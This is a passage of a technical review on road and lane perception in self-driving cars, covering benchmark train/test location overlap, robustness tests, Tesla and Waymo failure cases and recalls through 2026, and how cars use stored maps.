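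Lane scores also depend heavily on how much overlap the benchmark demands. *PoseDriver* draws each lane line 30 pixels wide and accepts a prediction if its IoU with the true line is at least 0.3. For a line shifted sideways by $s$ pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{30-s}{30+s}$$

so a limit of 0.3 tolerates a shift of 16 pixels, 0.5 tolerates 10, and 0.75 tolerates only about 4. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 10 pixels at a distance of 20 m is 20 cm on the road, and 4 pixels is 8 cm.

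In *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026), the best model scores 79.1 on CULane at the usual limit of 0.5 and 60.9 at the stricter limit of 0.75. Many of the lines that count as found at the usual limit are therefore noticeably out of place.

### Testing on the training streets

The most serious problem with the map benchmarks is that roads in the test set also appear in the training set. nuScenes covers only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, its cars drove many of the same streets repeatedly, and its recordings are divided into training and test sets by time. That works for detecting cars and pedestrians, because the traffic is different on every visit, but the lanes and kerbs stay the same.

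Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, the figures were 45% and 42%.

They then drew geographically disjoint splits, in which no test location appears in the training data. They set the borders by hand so that each part kept a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, on nuScenes, of weather and times of day. About 1% of the nuScenes samples were still near a training sample across a border, but removing them made almost no difference.

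When existing models were retrained on the new splits, their average score fell by more than 35 mAP on nuScenes and by more than 12 on Argoverse 2, and adding lidar did not prevent the drop. MapTRv2's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on the nuScenes test set and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models, including their own MapLightning. The original-split scores in this table come mostly from each model's own paper, and all scores are for validation sets. StreamMapNet and MapTracker carry over information from earlier images.

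| Model | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, disjoint | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 50.3 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 26.1 | 70.3 | 50.7 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

MapTracker's lead over MapTRv2 on nuScenes shrinks from 14.6 points on familiar roads to 0.8 on new ones, and on Argoverse 2 it disappears. Most of MapTracker's improvement is therefore limited to familiar roads. MapLightning's gain is more convincing because its lead over MapTracker on nuScenes grows from 1.6 points on familiar roads to 7.8 on new ones. Part of that lead comes from using images from four moments, but with images from only one, MapLightning still scores 30.1, higher than every earlier model in the table.

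The score on new roads depends on the split used. MapLightning scores 35.3 on one disjoint split of nuScenes and 45.8 on another, drawn up by StreamMapNet's developers. Little overlap remains in either split (0.9% and 2.1%), so most of the 10-point difference probably comes from which places ended up in the test set.

Researchers still publish scores on the original split. *ReSMap* (2026) reports 84.9 mAP on it using satellite images, but warns that the overlap may make models seem to generalise better than they do.

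### How memory raises the score

A network can predict the layout of a familiar street accurately without detecting the lane lines. If its training data included a junction and the matching map, it may be able to reproduce the layout from just a shopfront or traffic sign in a new image. Lilja and colleagues compare this to locating the car on a stored map and copying the layout from it.

MapTR's predictions showed signs that it had memorised places from its training data. Although it uses only the current images, it correctly drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind lorries and barriers. When it was trained on the disjoint split, which keeps training and test locations separate, it drew neither.

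Developers normally train on only some of the images in nuScenes. Lilja and colleagues also retrained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 mAP on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the disjoint split. More images of the same streets help a model memorize those streets but do very little to improve its performance on roads elsewhere.

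*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) provides a check on whether the disjoint test areas might simply be harder. Its model, which adds aerial photographs to the car's own sensors, scores 84.4 mAP overall when trained and tested on the original split, but only 54.0 on the test samples that lie outside the training area. When trained and tested on the disjoint split, it scores 54.7. The two scores for new places are close, although the first comes from a small number of samples.

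Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, ran a cleaner comparison on NAVSIM, a benchmark for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained each planner twice, once on the original split and once on a geographically disjoint one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split had often seen the same place on another drive, while the other version never had.

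NAVSIM scores run from 0 to 100, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero. The three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they could not rely on memory of roads seen in training. A fourth planner, which receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so some of the loss comes from other differences between the training sets. Location explains most of it, however. DiffusionDrive, the planner with the largest loss, lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction and 0.7 points everywhere else.

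The averages understate the danger, because most of the loss in score came from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%.

Two of the planners also draw a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of that map lies outside the cameras' view or behind other objects. With the memory, DiffusionDrive's IoU for road surface was 0.66 where the road was visible and 0.65 where it was hidden, compared with 0.54 and 0.48 without it. Poh and colleagues also removed map drawing from the training to test whether the map labels were causing the memorisation, but DiffusionDrive's gap stayed at about 5.5 points.

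Löwens and colleagues found contrary evidence when they removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data. DrivoR, another of these planners, showed no drop on a test that includes computer-generated views from slightly off the recorded path. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain good planning scores. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on real recordings, two other planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. Both results may be right, since altered views could make a place harder to recognise, but Poh and colleagues leave that question open.

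Memory of a place can help a model, as knowing a junction helps a driver, but it can also override what the cameras show. In one of Poh and colleagues' examples, the labels omit a piece of drivable surface that seems visible in the images. The models with the memory also omit this surface, while the models without the memory include it. A model that reproduces an old label could also reproduce an old lane layout after roadworks have changed it.

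### New districts and new cities

The disjoint splits test on new streets in cities also used in training. Lilja and colleagues therefore ran a harder test that kept whole cities or districts out of training, and averaged the results over several ways of dividing them. MapTRv2 scored 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2, about 5 and 8 points lower than on the disjoint splits.

On nuScenes, MapTRv2's accuracy falls far more between its training streets and new streets in the same district than between those new streets and a new district. Its accuracy also varies by city. On Argoverse 2, it scored 48.8 in Pittsburgh and 47.2 in Miami, but when trained on those two cities, it scored 40.5 in the other four.

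Neither dataset tests a move to a new country. All six Argoverse 2 cities are in the United States. The nuScenes models were tested in districts of Singapore after training on Boston and at least one other part of Singapore, so their training data already included left-hand traffic and local road markings.

A new European dataset gives some idea of how much these benchmarks leave out. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) recorded 339 km of driving in Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen and labelled details a driverless car needs, such as types of lane marking and traffic signs. MapTRv2 scored 8.2 mAP over 46 classes, even though they trained it from scratch on this data and it did not have to transfer anything from another country.

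That number can't be compared directly with the 26.7 on nuScenes, because the nuScenes score covers only three classes. MapTRv2 scored 28.2 on lane centrelines, 7.6 on the nine kinds of lane marking and 1.8 on traffic signs. Telling a dashed line from a solid one is harder than finding a line, but a car that changes lanes has to do it.

### How far would more data close the gap?

MapTRv2 scores 26.7 on new streets in nuScenes and 53.1 on new streets in Argoverse 2, which has about four times as many training samples. *MapGCLR* (Merkert, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much of that difference comes from the amount of data. It reports results for MapTRv2 trained on increasingly large shares of Argoverse 2 and tested on drives whose surroundings hardly appear in the rest of the dataset.

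| Share of the data used, with labels | mAP |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.5 |
| 5% | 13.3 |
| 10% | 22.0 |
| 20% | 31.0 |
| 40% | 39.8 |

Each doubling of the data added between 7 and 9 points, and the gains had not shrunk by the last row. At that rate, quadrupling the data would add about 18 points, or two thirds of the 26-point difference between the datasets.

But Argoverse 2 takes its samples closer together, so not all the extra samples come from new places. When Lilja and colleagues divided the ground into cells 60 m long, Argoverse 2 had samples in only 1.7 times as many cells as nuScenes. If accuracy depends on the number of places, as the experiment with four times as many images suggests, the same rate gives only about 7 points. Both figures are rough, because Merkert and colleagues score five kinds of line rather than three. The amount of data probably explains a good part of the gap,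 and differences in streets, cameras and labels explain the rest.

Some of the added data can be unlabeled. Merkert and colleagues also trained the network to produce similar internal features whenever two drives passed the same spot, which requires only images and accurate positions. When 5% of the data had labels, this training raised the score from 13.3 to 18.9. The gain shrank as more of the data was labeled, falling to 3.9 points at 20%.

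### Moving a model to another car

Switching datasets usually changes the car's sensors as well as the city. The nuScenes cars have six cameras and one lidar, while the Argoverse 2 cars have seven cameras and two lidars, mounted in different positions from those on the nuScenes cars.

*SemVecNet* (2024) measures transfer as the score on the new dataset divided by the score on the old one. Its model, designed to handle different sensor layouts, kept only 33% of its score when moved from nuScenes to Argoverse 2, and 25% in the other direction. MapTRv2 did worse because the part of the network that converts images to a top-down view was fitted to one camera arrangement. *GenMapping* (2024), another attempt to make models less dependent on their cameras, reports ratios between 13% and 25%.

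These figures combine the effects of new streets, sensors and labelling rules, so they cannot show which of the three reduces accuracy most. They do show that a developer cannot train a map model on one public dataset and install it in any car.

Training on a small amount of data from the new area can recover much of the lost accuracy. Mazumder and Flohr trained their lidar model on nuScenes and tested it on Argoverse 2, where its mean IoU was 23.2. After one pass through 10% of the Argoverse 2 training data, it reached 46.5, and after six passes, 50.8. Three camera-based systems trained on the full dataset scored between 41.8 and 43.6.

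Much of what the network had learned in Boston and Singapore was evidently still useful and only needed adjusting. Some of the recovered accuracy may also come from memorization, given the overlap in Argoverse 2's original split. Either way, adjusting the network with local data helps a company that can collect that data before it opens a service in a new city, but not a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of road while driving.

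### Snow, dead cameras and wrong calibration

Sensors also fail or get dirty. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, used software to damage the nuScenes validation data in 29 ways, including snow, fog, darkness, motion blur, missing images and dead cameras. They applied the damage to 31 map models and variants. For each kind of damage to a single sensor type, they tested three levels of severity and calculated the share of the normal score that survived:

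$$\text{share kept} = \frac{m_1+m_2+m_3}{3\,m_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $m_1$ to $m_3$ are the mAP scores at the three levels and $m_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on undamaged data. A model that normally scores 60 and falls to 45, 30 and 15 keeps 50%.

With degraded input, camera-only models kept between 41% and 57% of their normal scores on average. The best of them, HIMap, normally scores 65.5, so its average fell to about 37. Snow lowered scores the most because it hid the road markings, and missing images and dead cameras were also difficult for every model.

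Simulated snow cut the scores of all the lidar-only models by more than 80%, because the flakes reflect the laser pulses. Data from a different type of lidar lowered the scores by about as much.

Combining cameras and lidar improves accuracy in undamaged conditions, where HIMap with both sensors scored 74.3, the highest in the study. Under damage, it kept only 42% of that score, or about 31 points, which is less than the camera-only version. The comparison is not quite fair, since the tests for combined systems included the complete loss of one sensor. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to designers assuming that both sensors would always work.

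StreamMapNet kept 55% of its score when it could use images from moments earlier in the drive and 47% when it could not, presumably because a missing image matters less if the previous one is still available.

All the image damage was artificial, whereas real snow also builds up at the roadside and collects tyre tracks. The main tests also used the original nuScenes split, so most of the models were tested on damaged images of familiar streets. If the losses from damage and from new places multiplied, MapTRv2 would score about 14 mAP on damaged images of a new street. The losses may not multiply, but there is no reason to expect snow to cause less trouble in a new place.

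Wrong calibration also sharply reduces accuracy on new streets, where Zheng and colleagues tested its effect. On nuScenes, the grid-based model fell from 26.7 mAP to 12.8 with the largest angle errors and to 7.5 with the largest position errors. MapLightning, which does not use the calibration, stayed at 35.3.

### Is stated uncertainty still useful in new places?

A model that makes more errors on new roads would be less dangerous if it also indicated where it was unsure. Some map models do this by predicting a scale $b$ for each point along with its position. The larger $b$ is, the less certain the position. A usual training loss for this is

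$$L = \frac{|e|}{b} + \ln(2b)$$

where $e$ is the error in the position. The first term penalises errors less when the model has declared itself unsure, and the second stops it from declaring itself unsure about everything.

Earlier work on the original nuScenes split found that adding this output barely affected map accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tested on new streets and found that it reduced MapTRv2's accuracy from 26.7 to 18.0 mAP and StreamMapNet's from 26.1 to 10.9, but MapLightning's by only 2.9 points.

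They suggest that the loss may be responsible. For a point 2 m out of place, the loss is 4.0 when $b$ is 0.5 m but 2.4 when $b$ is 2 m, so the network can reduce its loss by raising $b$ without moving the point. The gradient that moves the point towards its correct position is then a quarter as large as at 0.5 m, so the network learns less from its hardest examples. This would matter little on familiar streets, where few points are far out of place.

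The uncertain maps may still be useful to other parts of the car. Zheng and colleagues gave them to a separate network that predicts where other road users will go. Its average error was 0.41 m with MapLightning's maps and 0.43 to 0.44 m with those of the three earlier models. Map accuracy seems only loosely related to prediction error here, since MapTR's maps led to slightly smaller errors than MapTRv2's, even though MapTR scored 12.2 mAP and MapTRv2 scored 18.0.

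None of this shows that the stated uncertainty is correct in new places. With this kind of loss, about 90% of errors should be smaller than $2.3b$, so if a model gives a $b$ of 20 cm, about 90% of points should lie within 46 cm of their true positions. A tester could measure this share on familiar streets and then on new ones. If it fell from 90% to 60%, the lines would be much less certain than $b$ indicated, and a planner that slows down only when $b$ is large would not slow down.

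### Public datasets and company fleets

Companies that operate cars can collect far more data than any of these studies used. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving, and Argoverse 2's 1,000 scenes total about four hours. CULane's images come from 55 hours recorded by six vehicles, according to *GFSR* (2026). A fleet of 100 cars driving eight hours a day would record 800 hours daily, more than 140 times the length of nuScenes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that Nvidia has released large fleet recordings, but without public labels, so outside researchers cannot easily use them to train or test map models at that scale.

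The difference in scale is a good reason not to treat 35 mAP as the limit of learned perception. Merkert and colleagues' scores were still rising steadily when they used 40% of the data, the largest share they tried. A company can also choose its own sensors, keep them identical across its fleet and label far more kinds of road.

A score from familiar streets does not show how a system will perform on new ones, even when the fleet is large. A taxi fleet that drives the same district every day collects many hours of data but few new junctions, much like the extra nuScenes images that added less than one point. A company that wants to claim its cars can handle new roads has to keep some places out of the training data and report results from those places, as academic researchers do.

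A company whose cars never leave one district could reasonably care only about accuracy on familiar streets. Its test should include streets that have changed since the training drives, because a remembered layout is wrong there.

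## How have road-perception systems failed in traffic?

Perception is only one of the things that can fail in traffic. The map may lack a road edge, the software may detect a hazard but prioritize something else, or the human supervisor may not be watching.

Official records help tell these faults apart, but not all are independent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, publishes recall reports written by manufacturers, so the stated cause is the manufacturer's own account.

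### A wedge of paving in Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was traveling south on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. Ahead, a paved wedge called a gore separated the through lanes from a left exit and ended at a concrete barrier. The car steered left into the gore, sped up from 62 to about 71 mph (114 km/h) and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier, killing the driver.

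A gore, the wedge of pavement between a road and its exit ramp, can look much like a lane. If the exit leaves the road at an angle of 3 degrees, the wedge is as wide as a 3.5 m lane after 67 m. For a short distance it has roughly the right width and a painted line on each side. Many lane finders, whether learned or hand-coded, check only those two features. Only the lane topology rules the wedge out, because it doesn't connect to a lane ahead.

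In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB attributed the steering to limitations of Autopilot's vision software. It said the driver failed to respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on a phone. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also called Tesla's method of monitoring drivers ineffective and noted that the car's emergency braking did not activate.

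Perception and supervision therefore both failed. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so the human was still responsible for driving, and an attentive driver could have steered back into the lane.

### A pole, some chains and a flood

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024 after an empty one hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. The car was driving down an alley to pick up a passenger and hit the pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) as it pulled over. The poles in the alley stood at road level with no kerb, and yellow lines marked the usable strip between them.

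According to Waymo's filing for that recall, number 24E-049, such a collision required three conditions at once. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", a measure of how much harm hitting it would do. And the pole stood in the car's intended path.

The car would probably have avoided the pole if either the map had included a hard edge or the score had been high. Waymo corrected both the map and the score. The case is a small example of why, when engineers rely on one component to compensate for another, the chance of both failing at once matters so much.

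Self-driving cars have also hit thin barriers, such as a chain across an entrance, that close a road even though the ground beneath is flat and clear. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo listed nine further collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between February and December 2024. The company said that software released that November had made such collisions much less likely. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025).

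On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

This time the car had detected the hazard, and the fault lay in what it did next. Detecting water gives the software a probability that the road is impassable, and something else must determine how high that probability has to be before the car stops. Suppose engineers consider driving into deep water 200 times as bad as stopping for no reason. The car should then stop whenever

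$$p > \frac{1}{1+200} \approx 0.5\%$$

where $p$ is the chance that the water is too deep. A car that puts $p$ at 10% and merely slows down has perceived the road well enough, but its threshold is far too high. More training images of floods would not necessarily correct that.

Waymo first used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from water, without changing how they responded to it. A software update followed, but another car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In San Francisco on November 18, several cars instead stopped in or near flooded streets, blocking intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. Five days later, it suspended the service again, this time before the storm arrived, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco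 storms* (2026).

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The industry had long assumed that freeways would be the easy part because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across traffic (The Verge, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026). Dickmanns started with motorways in the 1980s for similar reasons.

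Waymo's cars made their first recorded entries into closed freeway sections in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. These zones were "pre-planned", so the cars could have received information about the closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

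On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The US manual on traffic signs and markings recommends that cones along a closed lane be no farther apart in feet than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 55 mph (89 km/h), that allows gaps of 110 feet (34 m), wide enough for a car to drive through. To treat the row as a barrier, as drivers do, software has to join the cones into one boundary. An occupancy grid alone will not do this, because the cells between the cones are free.

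In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger on one trip that month, described approaching a construction zone. Lanes were merging, one had disappeared, and signs, flashing lights and police were in the distance. The car sped up and drove through the zone, with police in pursuit.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again the day after the seven entries, and on June 17 it filed recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the cars in the May entries failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better perception would address the first cause, but a car that recognises a closed lane and enters it anyway, perhaps to avoid a queue or a merging lorry, needs different priorities. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars each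 cause applied to.

In response, Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher against other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its advance information about planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

Waymo began installing the new software on June 16 and said it began returning to freeways on June 25. The return was evidently gradual, since on July 29 *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just beginning.

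Waymo's cars again entered closed lanes in the autumn, eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to the filing for recall 26E086 quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6, Waymo made a change intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, bringing the total to 11.

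Also on November 6, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. The road ahead is left empty, and nothing about its lane lines, edges or asphalt indicates that a car must stay back. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

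On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from both testing and carrying passengers on the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over earlier ones in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

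The DMV's dates do not quite match Waymo's. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which its spokesperson dated to November 5, according to Kelety (2026) of the Associated Press. Waymo's filing lists three cars entering closed lanes on November 9. If both dates are right, these were separate events, and the Burlingame cars are among the first eight in the filing. The filing's total is 11 in either case.

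Waymo then suspended freeway service throughout the United States, and on November 19 it filed two recalls. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Recall 26E086 concerns cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

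The other recall, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) adds that the car stopped, crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer, and it then moved forward because the intersection looked clear. The officer's signal to stop still applied. Waymo finished updating the software for this on November 6.

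### Why the repairs did not last

Waymo tried to fix the freeway problem in April, June and November, but its cars entered closed lanes again after each attempt. Koopman, writing after the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, considers this the company's third such case. The flooded-road problem followed a similar course, as did a December 2025 recall over cars that stopped for school buses and then set off too early. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

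The variety of rare road scenes may explain why the failures shifted from closed ramps in April to gaps between cones in May. It does not explain why cars entered lanes marked by cones on November 9, nearly six months after Waymo had identified that kind of failure. Either the software had learned the May scenes too narrowly, or it still gave priority to something else on the road. The published parts of the record do not show which.

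Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, citing an interview with The Verge, reports that Koopman also suspects Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end learning. Such a system can make mistakes when something familiar appears in an unusual setting.

The idea is plausible, but cones were also a problem for Waymo's older software. *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic* (Hawkins, 2021) describes a minivan that stopped at an intersection in Chandler, Arizona, because cones blocked its lane. When a support crew arrived, the minivan drove off, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road. The older car stopped too readily, whereas the cars of 2026 did not stop when they should have. Blaming the training method would require a test of Waymo's old and new software at the same roadworks,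 and nobody has published one. VaMP, which was hand-coded throughout, lost its lane at German roadworks in 1995, but a person on board could take over.

Speed makes every such mistake worse. A car braking at 3 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h) and about 140 m from 65 mph (105 km/h). Remote help is also less useful on a freeway. Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, told KJZZ in *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. If a remote helper takes three seconds to reply, a car at that speed travels 94 m before the reply arrives. A taxi that is unsure about some cones can stop and ask on a city street, but stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous.

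### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Where the fault lay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, gore in Mountain View, 2018 | Perception and supervision | NTSB investigation |
| Waymo, pole in Phoenix, 2024 | Perception and map | Waymo's filing |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Priorities, after correct detection | Waymo's filing |
| Waymo, closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Perception, and probably missing closure data | Waymo's filing and its choice of remedy |
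| Waymo, cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Perception, priorities or both | Waymo's filing |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Recognition and response, in unknown proportions | Waymo's filing |
| Waymo, traffic break, November 2026 | Unknown | Video and the DMV's statement |

Only the first case is based on an independent investigation. In the others, except the traffic break, the company that built the system also diagnosed the failure. "Failing to recognise" could mean anything from missing a cone to detecting the cones but not joining them into a boundary. The difference affects the choice between rules and training, because better training data could help with a missed cone, while a short written rule might be enough to join detected ones.

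In most of these cases, the systems also misjudged drivable space or topology rather than lane lines. Benchmarks that score lane dividers and road boundaries would have missed nearly all of these failures. On Route 101 on May 18, for example, a model that drew every painted line correctly would have received a perfect score even though a lane was closed.

### Tesla's current system

Tesla's newer driver assistance, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also needs a human to watch the road. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2025 after 58 incident reports (a number also given in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). Some reports described cars running red lights. Others concerned road geometry, with cars crossing double yellow lines, entering oncoming lanes or trying to turn the wrong way into a road.

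A year earlier, NHTSA had begun another investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi a day after the vehicle launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Opening these investigations did not establish what caused any of the incidents. A car that entered the oncoming lane may have misread the lines, or it may have read them correctly and planned a bad turn. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of the older Autopilot, finding that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part. That finding mainly concerns supervision, as does half of the NTSB's conclusion about the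 Mountain View crash.

### Deliberately altered road markings

Security researchers have also examined whether someone could deliberately mislead a car by changing the road surface. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, placed a few small stickers on the ground and got a Tesla on Autopilot to treat them as a lane line leading towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because a driver can take over at any time.

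*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers computed patterns that looked like ordinary road dirt and tested them mainly on recorded drives and in simulation. More than 97% of the attempts steered the car out of its lane, in less than a second on average, too fast for most drivers to react.

These attacks exploit a weakness specific to trained networks. Small changes to an image, chosen with knowledge of the network, can alter its output far more than random dirt would. But hand-coded systems can be fooled too. A strip of white tape of the right width would produce a strong response in MIT's paint filter, with no computation needed to design it.

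The results apply to camera-based driver assistance from several years ago. Neither study tested a robotaxi that also has lidar and a stored map, which should make a false line easier to reject, and the results don't establish how Tesla's or Waymo's 2026 software would respond. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that draw local maps and found that they tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. Interference at a fork, where the sides differ, could make a model miss the branch. That study attacked the cameras' view rather than the paint, so it is only indirect evidence about altered markings.

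### Crashes per mile

Waymo's cars have failed at closed lanes, but the company reports a low crash rate. Rivers notes the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. In December 2025, BGR gave Waymo's figures as 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo compiled all of these figures and chose which human drivers to compare its cars with.

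The Los Angeles Times analyzed the crash data that companies must report to NHTSA and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. The newspaper also reports that Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Both can be true if the distance driven grew faster than the number of crashes. For example, if crashes tripled while distance grew fivefold, the rate per mile would fall by 40%.

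Tesla publishes crash figures for cars using its driver assistance, but a human was supervising those cars, so the figures cannot show how often the software would have crashed without supervision.

None of the closed-lane entries affects Waymo's crash rate. The 13 in the spring caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo says the same of the 11 in the autumn. A company's crash rate can therefore fall while its cars repeatedly drive into places where people are working on foot. The DMV acted on the entries before any injury was reported.

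Judging the freeway problem requires the number of entries per freeway mile, but Waymo's June filing gives the entries and not the miles. The number of trips allows a rough estimate. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in November. At that rate, it would have made about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, or one entry for every 260,000 trips. Most of those trips probably never used a freeway. If one in ten did, there was one entry for every 26,000 freeway trips, and only a fraction of those trips would have passed a closed lane.

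## How do today's vehicles combine learning, maps and written rules?

The Waymos that entered closed lanes in 2026 already combined trained networks, stored maps and written checks on the planned path. Most systems on the road are similar mixtures, but they differ in where they use each component. This matters because a component that helps in one situation can cause trouble in another. For example, a stored lane line is useful in fog but misleading after roadworks.

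### Locating the car in a stored map

With an HD map, the software can look up the lane lines once it has worked out where the car is on the map, so it no longer has to find every line in the image.

Ordinary satellite positioning can be several metres out, more than the width of a lane, so it supplies only a first guess. The software refines the guess by matching objects its sensors detect, such as poles, kerbs and painted lines, with the same objects on the map. It searches for the position and heading $p$ that bring the two sets closest together:

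$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \sum_i \lVert T_p(z_i) - m_i \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is a detected object's position relative to the car, $T_p$ converts that position into map coordinates assuming the car is at $p$, and $m_i$ is the object's mapped position. If the first guess puts every detected pole and kerb 0.8 m to the left of its mapped position, moving the car's estimated position 0.8 m to the right removes the mismatch.

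A long straight kerb helps to fix the car's sideways position but not how far along the street it is, because the kerb looks the same 10 m further on. A pole or a stop line helps to fix the position along the street. Where there are few such objects, as in a smooth-walled tunnel, the software has to rely on wheel speed and motion sensors, whose errors build up. An error of half a degree in the car's heading also shifts the expected position of a lane line 50 m ahead by 44 cm.

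Once a car has located itself on a map, it can use the map to find lanes and road edges that are hidden by a lorry or beyond the range of its sensors. The map also shows how the lanes connect, which is hard to infer at an unpainted junction. The perception system must still detect other road users, anything that has changed since the map was made, and the landmarks used to locate the car.

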